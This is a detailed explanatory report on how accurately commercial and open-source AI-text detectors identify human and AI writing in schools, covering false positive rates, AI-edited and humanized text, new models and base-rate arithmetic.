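GPTZero's 100% miss rate comes from the way its scores bunched at the two ends of the scale. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 left its false positive rate at 0.71%, or about 14 human texts. Those 14 scored as high as AI writing, so the only setting that cleared them flagged nothing. GPTZero would have been about as good as Pangram on some models for a school that could accept a false positive rate of 0.7%, but unusable for one that insisted on 0.5%.

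Pangram did well even under the strictest cap, 0.01%. It wrongly flagged one human text and missed 1% to 2% of the AI ones.

RoBERTa, the open-source detector, is a classifier that OpenAI trained in 2020 to recognize text from GPT-2, a model several generations older than ChatGPT. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of the human texts. Meeting the caps on false positives required a threshold so strict that the detector missed nearly all the AI texts.

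This is odd, because what appears to be the same software, under the name GPT-2 Output Detector, classified 26 of the 27 unaltered documents correctly in the 2023 test. Newer chatbots can't explain the change, since they don't affect how a detector scores old human writing. The two teams must have used very different texts or run the software differently. The good results in this study came from the commercial products, and a teacher shouldn't expect the same from a free detector found online.

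The University of Chicago and a Google Cloud research programme funded the study, and Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest. Google makes one of the four AI models but none of the detectors.

### Text from the models of 2026

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in June 2026 with newer models and newer versions of the same three commercial detectors. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, with five from each of 99 well-known authors. They were split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 99 passages, 297 in all, from plain requests such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Epoch removed titles and headings so that the detectors could not rely on formatting, and took each detector's verdict at its default setting.

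Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, not even as "mixed". Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. All three caught almost all of the plainly prompted AI text: Pangram missed none of the 297 passages, Originality.ai one and GPTZero two. (They did worse when a model imitated a particular author.)

Of Originality.ai's 19 errors in Epoch's test, 16 were in fiction, where it flagged about one human passage in ten. In the 2025 Chicago study, it had wrongly flagged only about one novel excerpt in 400. The Chicago excerpts came from novels published before 2000, while Epoch used short fiction that writers had posted online, and the detector may also have changed between the two tests. Whatever the reason for the difference, a school could not have predicted one result from the other, even though both tests used the same company's detector on fiction.

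The exception mentioned at the start comes from a test of four detectors in the International Journal for Educational Integrity, also from 2026. The researchers produced 40 papers with ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which searches the web and writes a long report from what it finds. An ideal detector would have rated all of them 100% AI. Pangram's ratings averaged 86%, although it rated one paper only 33%. GPTZero and Copyleaks, another commercial detector, both averaged 14%, and neither rated any paper above 39%. Turnitin gave 21 papers a score of zero and the other 19 an asterisk, so a teacher would not have seen a positive number for any of them.

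The researchers suggest that Deep Research was more advanced than the ordinary chatbot they used for other parts of the study. The format may also have mattered, because a long report assembled from web pages can carry over a good deal of wording from its sources, while Epoch's 500-word passages were entirely the model's own prose. A student writing a research essay is more likely to want the long report. Epoch's miss rates of 0% to 1% should therefore not be taken as the rate for AI-written coursework in general.

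### Application essays from before ChatGPT

Students' writing is usually less polished and less distinctive than that of published authors, so published authors are a poor stand-in for them. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used a closer match, 7,462 applications to a public policy master's programme in the United States from 2020 to 2025. Each application included five essays of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline fell one day after the release of ChatGPT, so the researchers treated every essay from the first three years as human, and any flag on those essays counts as a false positive.

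They ran the essays through GPTZero and Pangram. The table gives the range of false positive rates over the three years, first as the share of essays flagged and then as the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

| What counts as a flag | Essays | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
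| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Both detectors rarely labelled a human essay "AI", and Isley and colleagues consider GPTZero's low rate consistent with the company's stated error rate. Counting "mixed" verdicts as flags raises Pangram's false positive rate from at most 0.1% of essays to as much as 2.8%. In 2022, nearly 12% of applicants had at least one essay that Pangram labelled "AI" or "mixed", although ChatGPT had been available for only a day. A school that treats "mixed" as grounds for suspicion therefore faces a much higher error rate than the widely reported one.

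These results also show how misleading a test on published prose can be. At 1.4%, the lowest of these rates for an "AI" or "mixed" label, Pangram would have mislabeled about seven of Epoch's 495 human passages. It mislabeled none, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Isley and colleagues used Pangram 3.1 and Epoch used the newer 3.3.2, so part of the difference may come from improvements to the detector. The rest probably comes from differences between the writers.

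The table may slightly overstate how often detectors wrongly flag human essays. The rates were generally highest in 2022, when a few applicants may have used one of the lesser-known AI writing tools that already existed, so some flags counted as errors may have been correct. But a school that submits files as they arrive could see more wrong flags than the table shows, because the researchers first used an AI model to remove headers and essay questions. Over all six years, this cleaning changed the label of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to something else, though many of those 865 may really have been AI-written.

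GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, and they thank one of its staff for helpful conversations, but it would be hard for a supplier to influence a count of flags on essays from 2020. The study's main weakness for schools is that application essays are personal statements, and detectors may handle lab reports or arguments about a set text differently.

### Turnitin and real coursework

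Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and Isley and colleagues all left out Turnitin, the detector that most universities already have. This is probably because Turnitin sells to institutions, while anyone with a credit card can buy access to its competitors.

In the independent tests that include Turnitin, it rarely flagged human writing. The human texts in the four-detector study were 40 graduate theses from before ChatGPT. Turnitin gave 37 of them a score of zero and three an asterisk, so a teacher would not have seen any of them flagged. Copyleaks and Pangram scored all 40 at zero, and GPTZero's highest score was 5%. In another test, the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan put 81 sample essays through Turnitin, as Luckhurst (2026) reported for Times Higher Education in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*. Some essays were wholly human, some were wholly the work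 of ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and some were a combination. Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays.

Its detection rate is much less certain. The detector identified all 18 unedited ChatGPT texts in 2023, if partly correct verdicts count, but none of the 40 Deep Research papers. These tests predate the October 2026 redesign of its English detector, so they measured a model that schools no longer use.

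The largest test on student work, *Trusting AI to detect AI* (2026), had less encouraging results. Published in Computers and Education with funding from Hong Kong Metropolitan University, it evaluated 13 detectors on more than 280,000 samples of coursework, theses and engineering code. The detectors did acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and on code. That finding pools commercial and open-source products, and RoBERTa's results show how much a weak open-source detector can lower a group's results, so it doesn't follow that the best commercial detector fails on a 500-word assignment. But the study uses the kind of work that teachers mark, which the more favourable tests mostly don't, and the difference between theses and short assignments fits what suppliers themselves say about length.

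*Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts* (2025) introduced another set of more than 900 student essays and 12,500 AI-generated ones for comparing detectors. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the UK's Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), mentions a study in which all 160 genuine student assignments scored zero. HEPI nevertheless concludes that there is no universal accuracy figure, because false positive rates vary so much with the tool, the sample and the settings, as they do in the results above.

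Some critics think no test of this kind can settle how accurate detectors are. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) object in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that AI detection, unlike plagiarism detection, rests on probabilistic estimates that nobody can verify. In a real case, the school doesn't know who wrote the essay, so it never finds out whether the detector was right.

Even when a school can't confirm who wrote a particular essay, it can measure the false positive rate on real student work by scanning essays from before ChatGPT, as Isley and colleagues did. The main doubt is whether students still write as they did in 2021. If years of reading chatbot prose have made their writing more like it, tests on old essays will understate the current false positive rate.

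The objection is much stronger for the detection rate, because nobody has a large collection of essays that students secretly had AI write and later admitted to. Researchers have to generate the AI texts themselves, and their prompts may be simpler than those of a student trying to avoid being caught. For this reason, Isley and colleagues did not try to estimate how many AI essays their detectors missed. A school can therefore be reasonably confident in a measured false positive rate, but it can only assume that a published detection rate applies to texts like those in the test.

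### What zero errors can prove

Several of these tests found no false positives, but the true rate may still be above zero. A detector that wrongly flags one in 500 human passages would flag none in a test of 495 about 37% of the time.

The earlier shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of texts is an approximation to an exact formula. If the true false positive rate is p, and each text is an independent trial, the chance of no errors in n texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

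p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 495 passages, this gives 0.6%, so Epoch's result is compatible with any true rate below 0.6% at the usual confidence level. The table applies the same formula to the other tests that found no false positives.

| Test | Human texts | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin in the 2023 test | 9 | 28% |
| Turnitin, Copyleaks and Pangram on graduate theses | 40 | 7.2% |
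| The student assignments mentioned by HEPI | 160 | 1.9% |
| Pangram and GPTZero in Epoch AI's test | 495 | 0.6% |
| Pangram in the 2025 test, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 | 0.15% |

The first two rows give very little evidence in a detector's favour. A test on 40 theses cannot rule out a false positive rate of 7%, which would be a serious problem for a university that checks 100,000 essays a year. Turnitin may well meet its own target of less than 1%, but these tests are too small to show that it does.

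Even the limit of 0.6% is a little optimistic, because the passages are not fully independent, as Epoch acknowledges. Five came from each author, and a detector that misclassifies one of a writer's passages may well misclassify the others. In the extreme case, where the detector always gets all five right or all five wrong, the test amounts to only 99 observations and the limit rises to 3%. The true limit is presumably between these two figures. Schools face the same problem, because a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may be flagged repeatedly while most classmates never are.

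An error rate measured on one kind of writing may not hold for another, however large the sample. The 0.15% in the last row applies to novels, news and reviews, so quoting it to a student accused over a chemistry report would be a mistake.

### How well people do

Teachers who distrust detectors sometimes rely on their own judgment to spot AI writing. Isley and colleagues tested a similar skill in five admissions officers from the same programme, using 100 essays from 2023 and 2024 that all answered the same question. GPTZero had labelled 50 of the essays AI and 50 human. Four officers rated all 100, and the fifth rated 60, on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI".

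Their ratings had an AUC of 0.70. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. In the 2025 test by Jabarian and Imas, the three commercial detectors had AUCs between 0.96 and 1, though on different texts.

An AUC of 0.70 is better than guessing but far too low to justify an accusation. When an officer's rating leaned towards AI, GPTZero had labelled the essay human about a third of the time. The officers also differed from one another, and one gave nearly every essay a 2, which suggests that this officer either struggled to tell AI essays from human ones or was reluctant to commit to a view.

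The comparison with detectors is not entirely fair to the officers, because nobody knew who had written these essays. The researchers scored the officers against GPTZero's labels, so an officer who correctly spotted an AI essay that GPTZero had missed was marked wrong. The 0.70 therefore measures how well the officers agreed with GPTZero. Given the detector's low false positive rate on the older essays, its "AI" labels are probably sound, but some of the 50 essays it labeled "human" may have been written by AI.

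Some people are much better at this. Jabarian and Imas cite a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing judge AI text accurately. A school might have a few such people on its staff, but they could not read every essay, and the school could not identify them by how confident they are. Teachers do have one advantage over the officers and the software because they can compare an essay with the student's earlier work.

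## What happens when AI only helped, the text was disguised, or the model is new?

Detectors are much less reliable when a text is neither wholly human nor plain chatbot output. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword human-written research abstracts, and two leading detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the reworded versions. The same detectors missed at least 96% of AI rewrites that had been run through a humanizer, a commercial tool that rewords AI text to avoid detection. A detector trained on older AI models may also detect little of the text written by new ones.

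### When AI only helped

AI-assisted writing is text that a person drafted and then edited, polished or translated with AI. To see how detectors treat it, Karr and three other researchers at the University of Notre Dame collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 came from 2013–2015, well before ChatGPT, and 336 from 2023–2025.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash then produced three new versions of each abstract. For the first, it reworded the abstract with no other context. For the second, it reworded the abstract with the whole paper as context. For the third, it wrote a new abstract from the body of the paper alone. The researchers ran everything through Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero and counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag. The table gives the share of abstracts flagged.

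| Version of the abstract | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Reworded from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Reworded with the paper as context | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Newly written from the paper | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Neither detector flagged any older originals, which fits the low false positive rates in other tests of unaided human writing. The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because some of their writers had probably used AI themselves.

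The second row matters most for students. Researchers did the work and wrote the abstracts themselves, and the AI model only changed the wording, yet Pangram flagged most of these texts and GPTZero flagged between a third and a half. GPTZero flagged fewer, but it also missed about 15% of the abstracts that the model wrote from scratch, while Pangram missed under 3%.

Moving the threshold made little difference. On the recent abstracts, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of light rewrites that Pangram flagged from 85.1% to 79.8%, and the share that GPTZero flagged from 49.4% to 48.2%. In the older group, Pangram gave at least a quarter of the light rewrites a score of 1.000, the top of its scale, so no threshold could have cleared them without clearing nearly everything else. Jabarian and Imas had suggested that a school could allow help from tools such as Grammarly by setting a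 strict cap on false positives, because the detector would then be unlikely to flag lightly edited work. They did not test edited text, and these results suggest that a strict cap does not work for this purpose once the AI has reworded whole sentences.

The results may differ for student essays, because the study used published abstracts, which are formal and short (about 180 words on average here). Karr and colleagues also asked the model to do more than correct grammar. They told it to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to change at least something. They call the result a stand-in for AI help that complies with guidelines, but many schools that allow a grammar checker would not allow this. Correcting only grammar would probably lead to fewer flags, but the study doesn't show how many fewer.

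Recording only whether each score was above or below 0.5 also hides how many light rewrites would have received a "mixed" or "AI-assisted" label. A teacher might react quite differently to "lightly AI-assisted" than to "AI-generated".

### Why the same flag can be right or wrong

Suppose two students at different schools write their own essays and have a chatbot polish the wording, and a detector flags both. The first school bans all use of generative AI, so the flag is correct and a low score would have been a miss. The second school allows polishing if the student wrote the draft, so the flag is wrong and a low score would have been correct.

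Pangram's 80.1% in the table is therefore a detection rate at the first school but a rate of unjustified suspicion at the second. Karr and colleagues avoid calling it a false positive rate in either case, because that term refers to human writing with no AI involvement. The detector responds to traces of AI in the wording, regardless of who supplied the ideas.

A school that permits grammar correction but forbids rewriting cannot apply its rule without knowing how much the AI changed, and a score on the finished essay does not show this.

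Researchers are trying to measure directly how much AI has edited a text. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a system that estimates AI editing word by word and adds up the estimates. The system scored a macro-F1 of 0.916 when sorting texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each category and averages the results, and a perfect score is 1.

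*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that two versions of EditLens, a tool for measuring AI editing, told AI-edited text from human text with 88% and 93% accuracy. They told edited text from fully generated text with only 66% and 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Another classifier in the same test did better at telling edited text from generated text (93%) than from human text (70%). A school that allows AI editing but forbids AI ghostwriting needs to tell edited text from generated text, the task on which EditLens did worse.

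Essays that combine human and AI passages cause similar difficulties. Lucky Atamhenwan tested Turnitin on 81 sample essays and found that it tended to overstate minor AI use and understate heavier use, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). This is a problem for schools that treat the percentage as a measure of seriousness.

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* describes a small trial of Pangram 4.1 in November 2026. The detector rated a 3,755-word article 93% human, although the article attributes many of its passages to ChatGPT. Some unchanged sentences also moved from one category to another when the text around them changed. A trial this small can't establish an error rate, but it is a reason to be careful with the sentences a detector highlights in a document that mixes human and AI writing.

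In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) concludes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify mixed texts. Hao works at ETS, which runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and reaches this conclusion even though he argues against banning detectors in the same chapter.

Human editing can also change a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Scores rose with some detectors and fell with others, which suggests that detectors respond partly to how polished the writing is.

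### When a student disguises AI text

Karr and colleagues also ran all their texts through a humanizer and scored them again. Before this step, Pangram missed 13.5% to 19.4% of the AI rewrites and GPTZero missed 38.4% to 44.2%, depending on the period. Afterwards, both missed 96.0% to 98.5%.

Jabarian and Imas had much better results with another humanizer in 2025. Depending on the genre and the AI model, Pangram missed 0% to 5% of the disguised texts, Originality.ai about 2% to 21%, and GPTZero about 26% to 77%. The two studies' results are roughly consistent for GPTZero, which struggles with disguised text, but they conflict for Pangram.

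*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) gives reason to doubt that one humanizer is simply better than the other. It analyses an October 2026 comparison in which 11 humanizers each rewrote 33 AI-written texts and seven commercial detectors scored the results. On a scale where 1 means that the detectors rated a text as certainly human-written, the humanizers' average scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.96. The brand that had defeated Pangram in the Notre Dame study scored lowest, at 0.13, while the brand that Pangram had resisted in 2025 scored 0.60.

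The timing of a test may explain more of the difference in results than the choice of detector. A detector company can train on a humanizer's output, and the humanizer's maker can then change its product. *one pager brief on pangram labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a table from Pangram's research that shows how much such training can help. Pangram's standard model caught 73% of humanized texts, a model developed for humanized text caught 94%, and GPTZero caught 35%. These are a supplier's figures, but they show how the same detector could do badly one month and well a few months later.

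The two studies also tested different texts. Jabarian and Imas disguised passages written by a chatbot, some nearly 1,000 words long. Pangram caught all the disguised novel excerpts and résumés, and its few misses were all in shorter genres. The Notre Dame texts were short, and most began as an abstract written by a person, so they may have contained fewer signs of AI to start with.

A school therefore can't rely on either figure for next term's essays. It can be fairly sure that some humanizers will defeat its detector at any given time, but it won't know which ones.

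Disguising a text can damage it in ways teachers can check. In the October comparison, each humanizer changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted passage in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. The tools altered quotations most, and none kept more than 4 of the 15 word for word. Most of these quotations were sample phrases or similar, so changing them did not always make the text false. In an essay about a set text, though, a reworded quotation is easy to find and hard for the student to explain. It doesn't prove AI use, because students misquote too.

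A student can also evade detection without a humanizer by having the AI model imitate a particular person's style. In Epoch AI's June 2026 test, Pangram missed 10% of such passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. All three caught almost every passage written from a plain prompt.

Detectors missed 1% to 5% of the imitations in fiction but 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing, which is closer to much university coursework. Pangram did worst on scientific passages by Gemini, missing 16 of 33. That sample is small, so the true miss rate could be well above or below half.

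Epoch's models imitated well-known authors, whose work may have been in the training data. A student's style might be harder to copy, but if a model did copy it well, comparing the essay with the student's earlier work would be less useful.

Researchers at FICS, a cybersecurity institute at the University of Florida, found that a simple change to the AI model made commercial detectors basically useless. In FICS's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026), Patrick Traynor, one of the researchers, says the tools cannot be used to decide cases of suspected AI use because people's careers are at stake.

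### When the AI model is new

A trained detector learns from the AI models that existed when its makers built it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) measured what happens as newer models arrive. The study used 4,000 abstracts from 2009–2018 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, a leading American science journal. Each abstract was rewritten by 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model reduced the abstract to its key points and then wrote a new abstract from them, so the content came from people and the wording from AI.

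The researchers trained their own detectors on these rewrites and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. A new model's text usually reaches schools before detector companies have trained on it, so the researchers also tested detectors trained only on earlier versions from the same AI developer.

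Most new versions caused little trouble. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors in the study, the older detector still caught at least 85%. The failures came suddenly, at two changes of generation:

- **OpenAI:** a detector trained on the versions before GPT-5 caught 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites.
- **Meta:** a detector trained on Llama 3.1 and 3.3 caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4. After training on all three, it caught 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the next Meta model in the study.

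Muse-Glimmer's writing wasn't undetectable. A detector trained on its rewrites caught 97.4% of them, so the older detector had simply learned the wrong signs.

Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Those trained on the three latest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A company that updates its detector for the newest chatbot has to keep testing it on text from older ones, because some students will still be using them.

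Vocabulary seems to explain much of this. Nakajima and Mizuno counted how often each version used each word and compared the versions with a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

For each word, p is its share of the text written by one version, q is its share of the text written by the other, and m is the average of p and q. The sums run over all words. The result is 0 if the two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. For example, if one version always writes "show" where the other uses "show" and "reveal" equally often, the divergence over those two words is about 0.31.

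The more the vocabulary of two model versions differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. A detector company or a large university could measure this difference as an early warning that a detector may do poorly on a new model, since it needs only a sample of the new model's writing. The correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary causes the failures, because another difference between the models could cause both.

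### Combining detectors

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two remedies that involved training on every available model. They ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each version, and flagged an abstract if any of them flagged it. They also trained one detector on rewrites from all 23 versions.

The side-by-side design caught almost all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, or about one in eight. Each detector alone flagged only 1%, but the errors added up. If 23 detectors made their errors independently, the share of human texts with at least one flag would be:

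1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 21%

The actual figure was lower because the detectors often misjudged the same abstracts. The pooled detector flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the newest version. It did well on most others, with a median miss rate of 2.8%.

Part of this contrast comes from the thresholds. When the researchers set one threshold for the 23 detectors as a group, the side-by-side design flagged about as few human abstracts as the pooled design and missed fewer of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

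| Design | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own threshold | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, one threshold for the group | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 33.8% |

The first row shows the risk when teachers paste an essay into several detectors and act if any of them flags it. Five detectors that each flag 1% of human writing could together flag a share approaching 5%.

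### How Pangram handled the same rewrites

The researchers also sent 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites from each version to Pangram 3.3.2. It labelled one human abstract AI-generated, a false positive rate of 0.02%, and the other 4,999 fully human. The researchers counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human, the most favourable way of scoring the product. The share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

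The researchers' older detectors had failed on text from GPT-5, but Pangram detected it more easily than text from any other version, presumably because the company had trained on GPT-5's writing by then. Across the 23 versions, the miss rate was not significantly related to release date.

Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so schools now use a newer version that may do better on Muse-Glimmer. The results also come from a single journal and concern rewriting. Version 3.3.2 missed none of Epoch's plainly prompted passages, so the 80% miss rate on rewritten abstracts should not be applied to essays a chatbot wrote from the assignment question.

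The differences between models still raise a question of fairness. All 23 versions followed the same instructions on the same abstracts, so two students could get the same help from different chatbots and receive opposite results. Their choice of chatbot could determine who escapes detection at a school that bans such help, or who comes under suspicion at one that allows it.

### The same pattern in essays

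Hao found a similar break in essays. Seven OpenAI models each wrote 400 essays in response to two public GRE questions, and Hao trained a separate detector for each model using perplexity, the measure of predictability that early commercial detectors relied on. Among the five older models, from GPT-4 to o3-mini, a detector trained on one could usually recognize essays from the others, with AUCs above 0.8 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Detectors trained on o4-mini and GPT-5 worked fairly well on each other's essays, but detectors trained on either the older or newer group worked poorly on essays from the other.

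This study is small, with two questions and 100 human essays in the test set. But it used a different kind of detector on a different kind of writing and still found a break between earlier models and GPT-5. That makes it less likely that the drop in the abstracts was a quirk of one method.

A detector that Hao trained on essays from all seven models recognized each model's essays very well, and Nakajima and Mizuno's pooled detector caught 95.8% of GPT-5's rewrites. Both studies suggest that retraining usually works once examples from the new model are available, although Muse-Glimmer shows that it doesn't always work completely.

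Free detectors that nobody retrains are a poor substitute. Nakajima and Mizuno tried four public ones, and each missed more than two-thirds of every version's rewrites. Wang and colleagues tested two of the same programs, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on government texts that GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had rewritten in a stereotypical AI style. The programs' AUCs were 0.37 and 0.39, so they usually rated the human text as more likely to be AI than the rewrite.

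### Who bears each error

Karr and colleagues argue that people who edit honestly are now more likely to be punished than people who deliberately evade detection. Pangram flagged 80.1% of the light rewrites of recent abstracts, but only 3.6% of the same rewrites after they went through the humanizer. A student who openly polishes an essay with AI could therefore face questions that a student who disguises a chatbot's essay avoids.

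A wrong flag harms almost entirely the student, who has to explain how they wrote the essay and may not have kept drafts that would help, even if the rules allowed everything they did. When the detector misses a disguised essay, the school gives the student a mark for work they did not do, and classmates who wrote their own essays compete with that mark. A school hears from students who dispute a flag but almost never from those who escaped one, so its records tend to make the detector look better at catching AI than it is.

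The argument depends on whether the school allows AI to reword a student's sentences. Karr and colleagues themselves warn against treating the two rates as the same kind of error, because the first is an error only if the school allows this. At a school that forbids it, both students have broken the rules, and the detector catches the one who did less to hide the AI use.

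## How many honest students would be flagged?

At the example university, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays would produce 800 to 950 wrong flags a year, depending on how many of the 100,000 essays are AI-written. At a rate of 0.1%, it would produce 80 to 95. Turnitin aims for less than 1%, and the strictest labels of GPTZero and Pangram wrongly flagged close to 0.1% of application essays written before ChatGPT. These counts leave out students who used AI in ways their school permits, who could add thousands more.

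### How many of the flags are wrong

When an essay is flagged, a teacher wants to know how likely it is that the student wrote it. The false positive rate is the probability that an essay will be flagged if the student did write it. Bayes' rule is used to calculate the first probability from the second.

Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Out of N essays, bN are AI-written, and the detector flags a share d of them, which makes dbN correct flags. People wrote the other (1 − b)N, and the detector flags a share f of those, which makes f(1 − b)N wrong flags. Dividing the wrong flags by all flags removes N:

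Share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + db)

The table applies this to the university's 100,000 essays, with an assumed detection rate of 85%. That rate is a compromise between the near-perfect results on AI text written from plain prompts and the poor results on disguised AI text.

| Essays that are AI-written | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
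|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 17,000 | 800 | 4.5% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 17,000 | 80 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 1% | 4,250 | 950 | 18% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 4,250 | 95 | 2.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 850 | 990 | 54% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 850 | 99 | 10% |

When fewer essays are AI-written, the number of wrong flags hardly changes, because most essays are human-written in every row of the table. But those wrong flags make up a much larger share of all flags. In a class where almost nobody uses AI, more than half of the flags could be wrong, even with a detector that meets Turnitin's target.

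In *Writing Under Surveillance*, Muhlbauer, a teaching fellow at the City University of New York, repeats a well-known estimate that a 1% false positive rate across 22.35 million first-year college essays would produce 223,500 false flags a year. The estimate assumes that humans wrote every essay. If AI wrote 20% of them, the total would still be about 179,000. The false positive rate matters far more, since lowering it to 0.1% would reduce that 179,000 to about 18,000.

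The base rate also affects scores that look like probabilities. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, notes that a score calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts may be wrong for a class with a different mix. In the balanced collection, an accurate score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1 that the text is AI-written. If only 5% of a class's essays are AI-written, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score gives odds of 49 to 19, or a probability of 72%.

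Schools rarely know their base rate, but they can see what share of essays their detector flags. Wrong flags can't make up a larger share of all essays than the false positive rate, so dividing that rate by the share flagged gives an upper limit on the proportion of flags that are wrong. If the university's detector flags 5.2% of essays and its false positive rate is 1%, at most 19% of the flags are wrong. In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, GPTZero labelled 29.4% of the 2025 essays "AI" with high confidence, compared with at most 0.3% in any year before ChatGPT. If the error rate has stayed the same, at most about 1% of the 2025 flags were wrong.

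The calculation requires a false positive rate measured on similar writing, because the rate a detector is set to can differ from its rate on other text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a free version of Pangram's detector to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period. If the false positive rate were 4.5% and 5% of essays were AI-written, half of the university's flags would be wrong.

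Free detectors can be far less accurate in languages their makers neglected. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found a free detector that flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh. If AI wrote 5% of submissions, about 94% of that detector's flags would be wrong, even if it caught every AI text.

When students disguise AI text, flags also become less reliable, because the detector catches fewer AI-written essays but still flags the same number of honest ones. If 5% of essays were AI-written, the false positive rate were 1%, and the detection rate fell from 85% to 40%, the university would get 2,000 correct flags and the same 950 wrong ones. The share of wrong flags would rise from 18% to 32%.

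### When the rules allow AI editing

Suppose students drafted 10,000 of the 100,000 essays themselves and then polished them with AI, as their courses allowed. Karr and colleagues found flag rates of 38% to 80% for reworded abstracts. At those rates, the university would get 3,800 to 8,000 flags a year on permitted work, at least four times as many as the 1% detector produces on unaided writing.

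Lighter editing would probably produce fewer flags. Even so, to estimate how many honest students it will flag, a school that allows AI editing needs to know how many students use it and how heavily, as well as the false positive rate.

### Counting students instead of essays

A student who submits ten essays a year for four years submits 40 in all. If each essay has the same chance f of a wrong flag, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is:

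1 − (1 − f)⁴⁰

By this calculation, an honest student has a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once during their degree if the false positive rate is 1%, and a 4% chance if it is 0.1%. If 8,000 of the university's 10,000 students never used AI, about 2,650 of them would be wrongly flagged at least once at the higher rate, and about 310 at the lower one.

Independence means that a flag on one essay doesn't change the chance of a flag on the next. This is probably not quite true, because students carry their vocabulary and sentence habits from one essay to another. An instructor interviewed for The Markup's *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* (2023) noticed over a semester that Turnitin kept wrongly flagging the same kind of writer. Visokay and colleagues found that wrong flags clustered within websites, probably because the detector reacted to page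 templates. A lab report template might similarly lead to wrong flags across a whole class.

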